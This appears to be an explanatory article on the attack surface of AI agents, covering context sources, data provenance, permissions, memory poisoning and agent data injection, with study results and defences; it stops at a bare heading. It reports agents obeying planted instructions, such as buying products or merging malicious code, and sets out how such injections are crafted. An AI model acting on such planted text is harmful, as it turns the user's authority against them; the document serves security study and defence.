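# Attack surface of AI systems: how context, the origin of data and access widen exposure to attack

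## What an attack surface is, and what sets it for an AI system

The attack surface of a computer system is the set of points at which an attacker can put something into the system, get something out of it, or make it act. For a web server, those points include its network ports, its forms and the files it reads. An AI system, meaning software whose behavior depends partly on a trained model, has all of these, but an attacker can also change what it does through an email, a web page or a shared document, without breaking into a machine. The size of the attack surface depends on what the model reads (its context), who could have written or altered that material and the system's own parts (provenance), and what the system's permissions let it use (access).

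### Measuring the surface of ordinary software

The idea began with Windows. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed counting a system's "attack opportunities" instead of its bugs. They picked twenty features that attackers had often used, such as open network sockets and enabled guest accounts, gave each a weight, and added up the weights for seven versions of Windows. Windows Server 2003 had the lowest total, which was consistent with its record against the worms of the time. But Howard, Pincus and Wing had relied on their own expertise to set the weights. In *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface*, Manadhata and Wing (2011) recall trying the method on Linux and finding no systematic way to set them.

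*An Approach to Measuring A System's Attack Surface* (Manadhata, Tan and colleagues, 2007) defines the attack surface more exactly, as the triple ⟨M, C, I⟩ of entry and exit points, channels and untrusted data items. An entry point is a method (a callable piece of the program's code) that receives data from outside, and an exit point is a method that sends data out. A channel is a means of connecting, such as a network socket. An untrusted data item is something stored, usually a file, that both the system and the attacker can reach. Untrusted data items matter a good deal for AI because an attacker who never connects to a system can still write to a file that the system reads later.

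Counting the items would treat them all as equally dangerous, so the measure divides each item's damage potential by the effort an attacker needs. For a method, damage potential is the privilege it runs with, and effort is the access rights the attacker must first acquire. Manadhata and colleagues tried this on two mail servers, Courier and Cyrus. They scored privilege as 5 for "root" (full control of the machine) and 3 for an ordinary user, and access as 3 if it requires a login and 1 if it is open to anyone. A root method therefore adds 5/1 = 5 to the total if anyone can reach it, but 5/3, or about 1.7, if it requires a login.

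| Mail server | Methods | Channels | Data items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courier | 522.00 | 2.25 | 72.13 |
| Cyrus | 383.60 | 3.25 | 66.50 |

(The terms listed for Courier's methods actually add up to about 474, but Cyrus's total is lower either way.) Cyrus has the smaller attack surface in methods and data, while Courier has the smaller one in channels, so an administrator has to decide which of these is the bigger concern.

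Attack surface measurements depend on judgement. When the same researchers compared two file-transfer servers, Wu-FTPD had the larger surface in methods if they gave the privilege levels values that were close together, and ProFTPD did if the values were far apart. A large surface does not mean the code is bad, but Manadhata and Wing still recommend shrinking it because software ships with undiscovered flaws, and a smaller surface makes them harder to exploit and less damaging.

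### How an agent works

An agent is a language model connected to tools, which chooses and carries out steps towards a task. The model itself only turns text into more text. The software around it, called the harness, assembles what the model reads, runs the tools and enforces the settings. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* sets out the cycle for Codex, the company's coding agent, and InfoQ (2026), a technology news site, describes the same steps. In outline:

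1. The harness assembles the context, which is everything the model gets to read at this step: standing instructions, descriptions of the tools, files, earlier messages, the user's request.
2. The model produces output. This is either a final answer or a proposed tool call, which consists of a tool's name and the arguments to run it with.
3. If it is a tool call, the harness runs the tool, using whatever accounts and credentials the operator has supplied.
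4. The harness adds the call and its result to the context and queries the model again. The loop stops when the model returns a final message.

A single request can set off hundreds of tool calls, and each one adds text to the context, up to the limit of the context window (the most text the model can handle at once). Outside material therefore keeps arriving during the task, after the user has stopped watching. A web page that the agent fetched at the third call may still be in the context at the fortieth, when the agent is about to send an email.

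### One stream of tokens

A language model receives its context as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The operator's instructions, the customer's question and a stranger's web page are all part of that sequence. The harness can label each part, but the labels are tokens too, and a model that follows them does so because training made that likely.

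SQL injection is an older security problem of a similar kind. Suppose a shop's website looks up orders by pasting whatever a visitor types into a database query. A visitor who types fragments of the query language instead of an order number can change what the query does. Parameterised queries prevent this by having the programmer send the command with a placeholder and supply the visitor's text separately. The database determines the query's structure from the command alone, so it treats the visitor's text as a value even if it looks like a command.

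A language model has no equivalent separation between instructions and data. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that the comparison therefore misleads engineers into expecting a similar fix. Developers can train a model to favour its instructions over instruction-like text in the data, and they can mark which passages are data. Both measures make an attack harder, but neither guarantees that separation, and David C thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever completely mitigate the problem in the model itself. Ordinary code around the model can still refuse a tool call regardless of the model's output, and David C advises putting most of the effort there.

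### Prompt injection

Prompt injection attacks exploit this missing boundary. Willison later pointed out that the name dates from May 2022, when a Twitter user asked whether services built on the language model GPT-3 were vulnerable to an equivalent of SQL injection.

In a direct prompt injection, the attacker types the malicious instruction into the system. In the first well-known example, which was harmless, Riley Goodside asked GPT-3 in September 2022 to translate a text from English to French. The text was an instruction to ignore the translation and output a silly phrase, and GPT-3 did so. Goodside made increasingly elaborate attempts to prevent the attack. *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) also reproduces one of these, in which the prompt warned that the text might contain such tricks.

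Indirect prompt injection needs no access to the system. The attacker plants text in content that the system will read, so that the system acts for the attacker. In David C's example, a recruiter uses a language model to score CVs, and a candidate hides a line in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. Greshake and colleagues described attacks of this type in 2023, and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (Hegelich, Sarhan and colleagues, 2026) quotes their diagnosis that applications built on language models "blur the line between data and instructions". In the older vocabulary, the CV is an untrusted data item. But the attacker now needs to know much less, because the hidden line is a sentence in English, whereas a poisoned configuration file must exploit a particular feature of the program that reads it.

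Such an attack can also leave none of the traces that security testers usually look for. *Rethinking Penetration Testing for AI-Enabled Systems* (Allahbakhsh, Bahari and Attar Raouf, 2026) describes an assistant that sorts security alerts and looks up background on them. Without stealing a password or touching a server, an attacker plants instructions in material that the assistant will retrieve. The assistant then downgrades a serious incident, and no analyst hears about it. Testing is needed to find out how often a given model would follow such instructions, but *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, advises operators to design systems on the assumption that the model may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

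### Whose authority the system uses

A planted instruction does little harm to a system that can only write text on a screen, but it can do more harm when the system has tools. *LLM agents security duality* (2026) notes that manipulating the prompt used to produce incorrect text and now causes incorrect actions. An attacker can therefore use the agent's permissions to perform actions the attacker has no right to perform.

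Security researchers call this pattern the confused deputy: a program with authority is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the original case, at a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler (a program that translates code) had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output, and one user named the company's billing file, which was in that directory. The compiler had permission to write to that file, though the user did not, and the billing records were lost. Hardy argues that the compiler held authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, and had no way to specify which one it was using for each file. The company tried adding a command to switch between the two, but soon found programs that needed more than two sources of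 authority. Hardy preferred to use capabilities, unforgeable references that both identify a file and carry permission to use it. The user would then have had to supply a capability for the billing file, which they did not have.

The compiler's mistake was predictable, because the same file name would have produced it every time. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists three ways in which the problem is worse for agents. An agent's behaviour depends on its prompt and on probability; its authority comes through a chain of people, operators, sub-agents and services; and the hostile request arrives inside a document or an email, whereas the compiler's user had to make an explicit request. In the paper's example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains text that asks for a payment. The agent passes the job to a finance agent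 but does not pass on the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service then receives a valid credential and pays, because it cannot detect that a stranger's email was behind the request.

Some definitions of a confused deputy are narrower. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines one as a case where (user, resource) ∉ R but (agent, resource) ∈ R, where R is the set of permissions. For example, an employee with no access to the personnel database asks the agent for everyone's salary, and the agent, which has access, fetches it. The user in this definition is the logged-in person who started the task. In the invoice case, that person might well be allowed to make payments, and the person without permission is the one who wrote the email, so the definition would not cover it. Both cases should count as confused deputies, but checking the user's permissions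 stops only the salary request.

Hardy's compiler was so easy to misuse because it had ambient authority, which *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) defines as authority that is "exercised, but not selected, by its user". The paper compares this to a world of doors without keys, where a door opens for anyone it deems worthy. When a program on a Unix computer opens a file, it presents no particular credential, and the request succeeds or fails according to the account the program runs under. Coding agents commonly work this way. Hegelich and colleagues observe that an installed agent inherits access to the user's files, credentials and network connection, whether or not the task requires them.

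The usual safeguard is least privilege, the rule that each part of a system gets only the permissions its job requires. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) states the rule and gives two reasons for it. It limits the damage from an accident or error, and it leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. In the article's airline example, a reservation agent can make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply but, unlike boarding staff, cannot print the full passenger list.

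### Systems that are not agents

Many AI systems have no tools and no loop, but the questions about context, provenance and access still apply to them. Anyone who can upload a picture to an image classifier, or hold an object up to its camera, can supply an input altered so that the classifier mislabels it. The classifier's access is whatever acts on the label, such as a gate that opens. A model trained on poisoned data took in the harmful input during training. Anyone who could add to the training set could have supplied that input, and the damage can appear wherever the model is later used. If a search assistant answers from a shared document store, anyone with editing rights to the store can steer its answers. Dehghantanha notes that a few planted documents can be enough, and that a store without access controls of its own may also return documents that the person asking has no right to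 see.

### An invented example: the support assistant

The following company and its assistant are invented. The assistant is an agent that answers a support mailbox, and it handles 300 messages a day. Its harness loads text from seven sources:

- the system prompt, which holds the company's standing instructions;
- customer emails;
- web pages;
- customer records, some of whose fields are free text;
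- a knowledge base that 40 members of staff can edit;
- the assistant's own memory file, where it keeps notes from earlier work;
- one third-party skill, an installable instruction file for a particular kind of task.

Its five tools let it search the mailbox, read customer records, fetch any web page, send email, and refund a customer up to $200.

Manadhata and Wing's terms fit this system fairly well. Customer emails are an entry point that takes an attacker almost no effort to use, since anyone can write to a support address, while tampering with the knowledge base requires a staff account or the help of someone who has one. Sending email is an exit point. Fetching a web page is both an entry and an exit point, because the request leaves the company before the page comes back.

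Their way of scoring damage fits the assistant less well. In a mail server, an attacker who takes over a method gains that method's privilege, so each entry point has its own damage potential. In the assistant, text from all seven sources ends up in the same context, from which the model proposes calls to all five tools. Nothing inside the model rules out any of the 35 pairings of source and tool, so a sentence in a customer's email can lead to a refund as readily as to a reply. Until something outside the model limits which sources can lead to which tool calls, even the easiest entry point to attack has the damage potential of all the tools together. David C similarly estimates the impact of an injection as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the tools.

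## Listing what the system reads

Most of the text in an agent's context comes from outside the user's request. When a programmer starts Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a project folder, the harness runs several commands of the version-control program Git and adds their output to the context. The output includes the messages from the five latest commits (saved changes), and a stranger may have written some of those messages. Mapping the attack surface therefore starts with listing the context sources, the places the harness loads text from.

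Li, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *What's in Your Agent's Context?*, drew up such lists for the harnesses of twelve widely used agents, most of them for coding. They confirmed 282 sources, between 15 and 41 per harness:

| Kind of source | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Configuration files | 97 | settings that contain instructions or name folders to load from |
| Third-party components | 79 | names and descriptions of installed skills and tools |
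| Memory and instruction files | 68 | the agent's saved notes; a project's rules for coding agents |
| Environment information | 38 | file and directory names, commit messages, the date |

Users see few of the sources an AI system reads. Google's Gemini CLI searches all levels of subfolders below the folder it starts in and loads any GEMINI.md files it finds. Claude Code looks for more instruction files whenever it opens a new folder, even one it has just unpacked from a download. Gemini CLI, Qwen Code and Cline list file names in the context, so a file's name can carry an instruction even if nobody opens the file. One source can also pull in others. Qwen Code, for example, follows import lines in its memory files up to five levels deep.

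Adding a file can also stop the system from reading another. In Codex, AGENTS.override.md replaces the AGENTS.md in the same folder, so a contributor who adds one can switch off the project's rules, including those for automated code review. A useful list therefore records which sources take precedence over others.

### Documentation, code and logs

Li and colleagues found that vendor documentation, the quickest place to look, often does not clearly disclose a system's context sources or the rules for loading them, and typically omits environment information altogether. Security advisories do not supply much of this information either. Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu (2026), in *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework*, sorted 470 advisories about OpenClaw, a personal assistant agent, and only 11 concerned the context window. Yet Li and colleagues confirmed 41 context sources in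 OpenClaw, more than in any other harness they studied. A likely reason is that advisories report bugs, and a harness that loads a file as designed is not malfunctioning.

Reading the harness code reveals sources that the vendor never documented, including ones that load only in rare circumstances. Doing this by hand is slow. Li and colleagues spent 40 hours listing 30 sources in Codex and 42 in Gemini CLI. They then built CoRA, a tool that uses a language model to read the code. It found 28 of the 30 sources in Codex and 38 of the 42 in Gemini CLI, with one false report.

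This method requires the code, which vendors of closed products do not normally publish. For Claude Code, the researchers used source code made public through a file in its installation package. Code on the user's machine also does not show text that a vendor adds on its own servers. The list also goes out of date. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the code of eight harnesses over one quarter and found that vendors were moving rules about the agent's behaviour out of the prompt and into configuration.

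Logging the assembled context shows what the harness sent to the model. CoRA traces each passage to its source by planting a random marker in a suspected source, starting the agent and searching the outgoing request for the marker. A log misses any source that did not load during the run, such as a plugin that nobody had installed. CoRA identified 463 candidate sources by reading the code. It set aside 161, mostly because an outsider could not put arbitrary text in them, and confirmed 282 of the remaining 302. It failed to create the conditions under which the other 20 load. The researchers checked by hand and found that CoRA had wrongly set aside 5 of the 161, including a language setting in the coding agent Aider that can hold a whole sentence.

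The methods work best together, and both need repeating after an update. Reading the code identifies possible inputs, and checking the request log confirms which of them the system reads. A customer of a hosted product who can see neither the code nor the requests has to rely on the vendor's description of what the product reads.

### Role and scope

Li and colleagues describe each source as a triple,

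S = (s, ρ, σ),

where s is the text, ρ (rho) is its role and σ (sigma) is its scope. Each source also has a lifecycle. Some load only when the agent starts, while others can load at any point during the task, so an inspection at the start does not cover them.

The role is a label that the harness attaches to each part of the context. OpenAI has five, from most to least trusted:

1. system, for the standing rules;
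2. developer, for instructions from whoever built the application;
3. user, for the person's request;
4. assistant, for the model's own earlier output;
5. tool, for whatever a tool returned.

Li and colleagues rank the roles in Anthropic's and Google's interfaces in four levels because these interfaces have no developer role. Vendors train models to follow the higher role when instructions conflict, but the harness assigns each text its role. For example, Codex and Claude Code give a project's instruction file the user role, whereas Cline and Kimi CLI give it the system role. Of the 282 confirmed sources, 183 enter in the system role and only 30 in the tool role. The 183 include commit messages in Claude Code, which outsiders can write.

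Scope describes how widely a source applies. Text with session scope disappears when the session ends. Text with project scope loads whenever the agent starts in that project, and text with user scope loads in every project on the same computer account. (Here "user" means the account, not the user role.) CoRA measures scope by launching the agent twice in one project and once in another folder. A marker that appears all three times has user scope, and one that appears only in the two project launches has project scope. Li and colleagues counted 27 sources with session scope, 181 with project scope and 74 with user scope.

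### How text gains role or scope

An attacker who can write only to a weak source can try to get the text copied into a stronger one. Li and colleagues call this context privilege escalation and distinguish two forms. Suppose the attacker controls source j, and similar text then turns up in source k:

- In message-role escalation, ρⱼ < ρₖ: the text comes back in a more trusted role.
- In cross-scope escalation, σⱼ < σₖ: the text outlives the session, or spreads beyond the project, in which it arrived.

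Content can outlast its session and change role at the same time. A web page enters the context as a tool result and would normally be gone after the session. If text on the page leads the agent to save an instruction in a project memory file, the harness loads that instruction at the next start, and in many products it does so in the system role. Nothing in the file shows the model that the instruction came from a web page. The change of role can determine whether an agent carries out a request. He, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Context Gets Root* that Codex refused a request it had read as tool output but carried it out once the harness presented it as a user message.

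Li and colleagues identified 16 attack vectors. Seven exploit the variety of sources, such as nested instruction files and directory names. Two involve forging the tags that harnesses use to mark off parts of the context or recognise tool calls. The other seven exploit a harness's rules for choosing, replacing, refreshing or running what it loads. The attacker must either control content that the agent will read or publish a component that the user installs, such as a malicious skill.

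To test these routes, CoRA paired every weaker source with every stronger one in the same harness, which gave 1,761 candidate paths. Of these, 940 raised the role, 640 raised the scope and 181 raised both. Each test had two rounds:

1. CoRA put an instruction in the weaker source, ran the agent and checked whether the text had reached the stronger source. It then deleted the original.
2. CoRA restarted the agent with an unrelated request, such as summarising the project. It checked whether the harness loaded the copied instruction and whether the agent obeyed it. The instruction was harmless, for example to add a tag to the reply.

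With GPT-5.5, the copied instruction loaded on 1,315 paths and the agent obeyed it on 1,034, or 59% of all paths tested. The counts for the smaller GPT-5.4 mini were almost the same, at 1,284 and 1,028. Results varied more between harnesses. With GPT-5.5, the agent obeyed on 39% of the paths in Aider and 78% in Cline. Two harnesses also ran with their vendors' own models. In Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 obeyed on 40 of 51 paths and Claude Opus 4.6 on 31. In Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro each obeyed on 65 of 102.

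Li and colleagues call all 282 sources vulnerable. The marker test shows that anyone who can write to one of them can get text into the model's context, but not that an attack will then succeed. They note that loading is mostly deterministic, while the model's later behaviour is not. In one of their demonstrations, Claude Code always loaded the skills in a downloaded archive once the agent read a file there, but the agent did not always use them. The first round of the path test also depended on the model, since the agent usually had to be persuaded to copy the text. Sources such as commit messages and nested instruction files deserve attention first, because the attacker writes them and the harness loads them, without the agent having to be persuaded to copy anything.

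The percentages could be higher for a determined attacker, because CoRA used one simple template for its instructions. Li and colleagues reported their findings to all twelve vendors or maintainers. OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged them, and Codex, Gemini CLI and Cline released new versions to reduce the threat.

### Memory

Memory makes cross-scope escalation easy because its purpose is to carry text from one session to the next. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four ways text gets into memory. A passage can tell the agent to remember something. A standing rule in the system prompt can tell the agent to save whatever seems relevant. The harness can summarize a long conversation and store the summary. Some agents also turn a finished task into a reusable skill. Only the first way requires a command in the planted text, which can otherwise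 look like a useful fact or a sensible procedure.

Dash and colleagues tested two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Planted text reached memory in 34% of attempts on OpenClaw and 67% on Hermes. Text that reached memory influenced a later session 17% of the time on OpenClaw and 65% on Hermes. Averaged across attack types, both steps succeeded in about 5% of attempts on OpenClaw and more than 40% on Hermes. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes saving more freely and loading its memory at the start of every session, whereas OpenClaw retrieves memories only when the model calls a search tool. The two agents also differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot show how much each design choice contributes.

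Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, isolated the memory system better by running the same tasks with five different ones. They added an attacker's instruction to one tool result in the first session, then followed it through the later sessions. With the model GPT-5.6 Luna and an instruction not tuned to any system, they found:

| Memory system | Runs in which it stored the instruction, at least in part | Later tasks for which it retrieved the instruction | Later tasks on which the agent acted on it |
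|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 99% | 90% | 21% |
| Memora | 98% | 86% | 20% |
| Letta | 99% | 65% | 15% |
| Mem0 | 61% | 57% | 8% |
| Graphiti | 98% | 33% | 8% |

Graphiti stored the instruction almost every time but retrieved it for only a third of the later tasks. Its search returns short facts about how things are related, which can omit the instruction even when the full record contains it. Inspecting the store alone would therefore overstate the danger from Graphiti. When Yang and colleagues tuned the instruction to each system, the share of later tasks affected rose for all five, to 46% for Letta and 9% for Graphiti.

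The attack succeeds less often when the memory already holds many harmless conversations. In a test that began with about 50 of them, the agent acted on the attacker's instruction in 5% of later tasks with Memora, the highest rate in the test, while the rate for Letta fell to zero. In 45% of the Memora runs, the agent acted on the instruction at least once, so 5% of tasks is still a lot for an agent in daily use.

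Exposure also depends on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) hid text in documents to make assistants store false memories about their users, such as a preference for a particular brand. GPT-5.5 stored them in up to 99.8% of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored only 15 of the 200 false memories aimed at the agent's actions.

An operator also cannot count on a planted memory disappearing on its own. *Zombie Agents* (2026) reports that cutting old text, summarising it and ranking it for retrieval do not reliably remove malicious instructions. Someone has to find the entry and delete it, which is difficult if the memory store does not record where each entry came from.

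### Shortening the list

The simplest protection is to load from fewer sources. An operator can uninstall unused skills and switch off directory listings where the harness allows it. The agent then has to make extra tool calls to look up what it needs, but the text arrives in the tool role and only when the task requires it.

Leaving out project instruction files may do less harm than their popularity suggests. *PrimeAgentOrchestrator* (2026) cites a count by Santos and colleagues in which 72.6% of 328 public CLAUDE.md files described the project's architecture. An agent can work out some of that from the code. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists two 2026 studies, by Gloaguen and colleagues and by Khatri, as null or conflicting evidence on whether such files help. Leaving out files that contain safety or testing rules is riskier, because an agent cannot infer a rule that appears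 nowhere else.

A harness can also be set to load nothing automatically from a folder until the user marks it as trusted. This would stop a downloaded archive from supplying instructions merely because the agent opened it. The user has to decide whether to trust each new folder, and until then the agent works without the project's conventions. Trusting a folder once is also a weak guarantee if its contents can change. A maintainer rightly trusts their own project, but a stranger's proposed change puts new files in the same folder. The harness could load instruction files from the version the maintainer has already accepted, but it would then ignore legitimate updates to those files during the review.

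Text from outside belongs in the tool role, whatever route it takes into the context. That includes file names and commit messages, which several harnesses now place in the system or user role. However, models are trained to give less weight to instructions in the tool role, so they would discount a project's legitimate rules along with an attacker's. A harness also has to keep the text in the tool role when it saves the text, summarises it or passes it to another agent. Otherwise the text can return to a role with more authority at the next step.

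Dash and colleagues recommend setting precise rules for what an agent may store in memory and recording where each entry came from. Scanning the text for suspicious commands is a poor substitute. PromptArmor, the best of the four detectors they tested, caught 84% of the attacks with recognisable signs of manipulation but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary content. Stricter rules make the agent less useful over time, because it doesn't store preferences and lessons that nobody thought to allow. Requiring a person to approve each entry preserves more of these but adds the work of reading every entry.

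Li and colleagues also want vendors to publish a context manifest that lists every source, with its role, scope and loading rules. They compare it to a software bill of materials, which lists the components inside a program. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes a broader "Agent Bill of Materials" that would also cover model weights, training data and tool servers, and would include a fingerprint of the system prompt so that anyone could detect a change. This proposal has no working prototype. A context manifest wouldn't remove any sources, but it would save each customer the work of finding them all again. It wouldn't limit what the agent can do, but the vendor would have to keep it accurate through every release. It would also save attackers some research, but they can already read the code of the open harnesses, so defenders probably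 have more to gain.

### The support assistant's list

In the hypothetical support assistant, a session covers one incoming email, and the project is the support mailbox. No source has user scope, because the assistant uses its account only for this mailbox.

| Source | Role | Scope | When it loads |
|---|---|---|---|
| System prompt, including the tool descriptions | system | project | at the start of every session |
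| Memory file | system | project | at the start of every session |
| Third-party skill | system for its description, tool for the rest | project | description at the start, the rest when the model uses the skill |
| Knowledge base | user | project | when an article matches the email |
| Customer emails | user for the new email, tool for older ones | session | on arrival, or when the model searches the mailbox |
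| Customer records | tool | session | when the model requests a record |
| Web pages | tool | session | when the model requests a page |

The copy of a customer record in the context lasts only for the session, but the record stays in the database, so any instruction in its free-text fields can re-enter the context when that customer writes again.

The new email is the weakest entry. Anyone can send one, yet the harness presents it in the user role, as though an employee had typed it. The harness could instead put a fixed request to answer the email in the user role and supply the email itself as a tool result. The model might then be less likely to do what customers legitimately ask, so the company should compare replies before and after the change.

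An attacker gains the most, in both role and scope, by writing to the memory file. If an attacker uses an email to get the assistant to save a note, that note enters the system role for every later email, 300 sessions a day, until someone deletes it. The company could let the assistant save only fixed fields, such as a product name or a preferred language. The assistant could then no longer record an unusual fix that worked, unless a member of staff added it to the knowledge base.

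The table also shows a less obvious loop. The assistant could copy text from a web page into a message to the company's own support address, and that text would come back as a new email, rising from the tool role to the user role. Discarding mail the assistant sent to itself closes the loop and takes almost no effort.

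## Working out who could have written each piece of data

Once an operator has listed the context sources, the next step is to establish everyone who could have written or changed the text in each one, including people who don't usually do so. For example, customers may fill in some fields of a company's customer database through a web form, even though the company regards the database as internal because only employees log in to it. Text in those fields is untrusted content, meaning any content that someone who isn't trusted could have written or changed.

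Outsiders often reach a source indirectly:

- A form copies their words into a database.
- A comment puts their words on a page that someone else owns, such as a product listing or a bug report.
- A shared file may be open to everyone who has the link.
- A search engine can return a page from any site it has indexed.

Even a well-policed source can have many possible writers. *PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) cites a conservative estimate that attackers could maliciously edit 6.5% of Wikipedia's documents.

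The person who adds text to a page may not have written it. If an employee pastes a customer's complaint into the company wiki, the edit history lists the employee, but the customer wrote the words. The possible writers of a page therefore include everyone whose text may have been copied into it. If an agent's memory file doesn't record where its text came from, its possible writers can include everyone whose text the agent has ever read.

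### Several writers in one record

One label per source is too coarse, because a single record can combine text from different writers. When an agent fetches an email, the mail tool returns a record with fields for the message ID, sender, subject and body. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, class the ID and sender as trusted because the mail service generates them, and the subject and body as untrusted because whoever sent the email chose them. If an operator labelled the whole record untrusted, the agent could not rely on the sender field to follow a rule such as "act only on requests from my manager". Labelling the whole record trusted would make the agent trust text written by any stranger who emailed it.

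In practice, the sender field deserves slightly less trust than this. The sender's software writes the "From" line, and the receiving service can at best confirm that the message came from the domain in that line. The sender can set the display name beside the address to anything.

### Agent data injection

A model can misattribute data even when every field is labelled correctly, if it misjudges where one field ends and the next begins. Choi and colleagues exploit this in an attack they call agent data injection. In their email example, the attacker writes a message whose body contains what looks like a second email record, with a trusted colleague listed as the sender. The mail tool returns one email, but the model reads it as two and attributes the second to the colleague.

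Two equations distinguish this attack from instruction injection, which is better known. I stands for the instructions, T for the trusted data, U for the untrusted data and A for the attacker's text. The symbol ∥ means that A is embedded in whatever precedes it, and ≈ means that the model's output is almost the same.

- Instruction injection: LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I ∥ A, (T, U))
- Agent data injection: LLM(I, (T, U ∥ A)) ≈ LLM(I, (T ∥ A, U))

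In both instruction injection and agent data injection, the attacker can write only to untrusted data. In instruction injection, the model treats the attacker's text as part of its instructions and abandons the user's task for the attacker's. In agent data injection, the model treats the text as trusted data, so the agent continues with the user's task but relies on false information about who wrote something or what a tool returned. A defence that only keeps data from passing as instructions therefore does not address agent data injection.

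The attack works because language models find boundaries differently from parsers, which are programs that split text by fixed rules. In JSON, a common format for tool results, quotation marks show where text starts and ends. If the body of an email contains a quotation mark, the mail tool puts a backslash in front of it so that every JSON parser treats it as an ordinary character. Such precautions stop SQL injection and similar attacks, which have to match the parser's syntax exactly. A language model instead infers where a field ends from the surrounding text, so an approximate imitation can be enough. With GPT-5.2, the attack on JSON succeeded 41.8% of the time with the backslashes in place, and 38.8% of the time when dollar signs replaced the quotation marks. The overall shape of the fake data matters more than the exact punctuation. Across the six models tested, complete fake records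 succeeded 31.3% to 43.3% of the time, while stray fake fields that did not form a valid record succeeded only 11.8% to 20.0% of the time.

Choi and colleagues ran 157 test cases. Of these, 112 used JSON records, such as emails and calendar entries, and 45 used web page structure. The models had to answer simple questions, such as who wrote the first comment or how many events a calendar contained.

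| Model | Attack success on JSON | Attack success on web page structure |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 41.8% | 100.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 40.3% | 100.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 34.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.3% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 31.3% | 33.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 43.3% | 93.3% |

The web rates are mostly higher, probably because web agents do not escape the marks that separate page elements, so the attacker can use the real marks. All six models date from 2025, and newer models may do better or worse.

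The attack also worked on three products, Claude for Chrome, Antigravity and Nanobrowser. A web agent's harness turns each page into a list of numbered elements, and the model gives an element's number to click it. Choi and colleagues posted a product review that imitated a list entry for a "Read More" button but used the number of the real "Buy Now" button. An agent asked only to summarise the reviews tried to click "Read More", but the number made it click "Buy Now" and buy the product. The attack failed on ChatGPT Atlas, which gives elements random identifiers that attackers cannot predict.

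The coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI mistook a stranger's comment on a bug report for a maintainer's and ran the command it recommended. In another attack, the description of a proposed code change contained a fake tool result showing harmless code. The same three agents reviewed the fake code and merged the real, malicious change. The agents asked for approval first, but their requests didn't reveal the deception to the user. ChatGPT and Claude, when connected to a mailbox, also named the wrong sender. The attacker must know the format of the agent's data. Choi and colleagues could often find it in open-source code or the agent's output, but had to get the models to reveal some formats.

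### Defences against agent data injection

Choi and colleagues tested defences on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking and travel tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the model. They added 108 agent data injection attacks and compared them with the benchmark's 935 existing instruction injection attacks.

| Defence | How it works | Success of agent data injection |
|---|---|---|
| None added | relies on the model's own training | 49.1% |
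| Llama Prompt Guard 2 | scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | has a model judge whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| IsolateGPT | makes a plan before reading outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | adds an unpredictable suffix to each name | 28.7% |
| CaMeL, no policy | keeps untrusted data away from the model that chooses tool calls | 25.0% |
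| CaMeL, normal | adds origin labels and rules for their use | 23.1% |
| Progent | restricts tool calls and their arguments by policy | 22.2% |
| CaMeL, strict | also labels data that untrusted data influenced indirectly | 0% |

Instruction injection succeeded at most 0.7% of the time in any of these set-ups, and only 0.2% of the time with no added defence. Data injection may have succeeded more often partly because those attacks were new, while the instruction injections were already public. But the defences also missed data injections because of how they work. Prompt Guard flagged 326 of the 935 instruction injections and none of the 108 data injections, which contain no suspicious commands. AlignmentCheck let 94 of the 108 through because the agent was still doing what the user had asked.

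Only strict CaMeL stopped every attack, but the agent using it completed just 36.5% of its tasks when no attack was under way, compared with 86.5% for the undefended agent. The result for normal CaMeL probably understates what origin labels can do, because Choi and colleagues traced its failures to a bug that dropped the labels when a model extracted values from a tool result. Assigning such labels is a separate problem from enforcing them during a task.

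Randomised names disrupt the agent's work much less, and it completed 83.3% of tasks. The random suffix stops an attacker from imitating a particular field, but not from adding an item to a list. When the agent added up a transaction history, a fake transaction still changed the total. In the tests outside AgentDojo, stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted fields also reduced the attack's success, to between 0% and 3% on JSON. But it damaged web addresses and file paths, and accuracy on ordinary JSON questions fell from above 81% to around 70%. Random names are therefore a sensible first measure for records with fixed fields, but they are not enough on their own.

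### False content under a correct label

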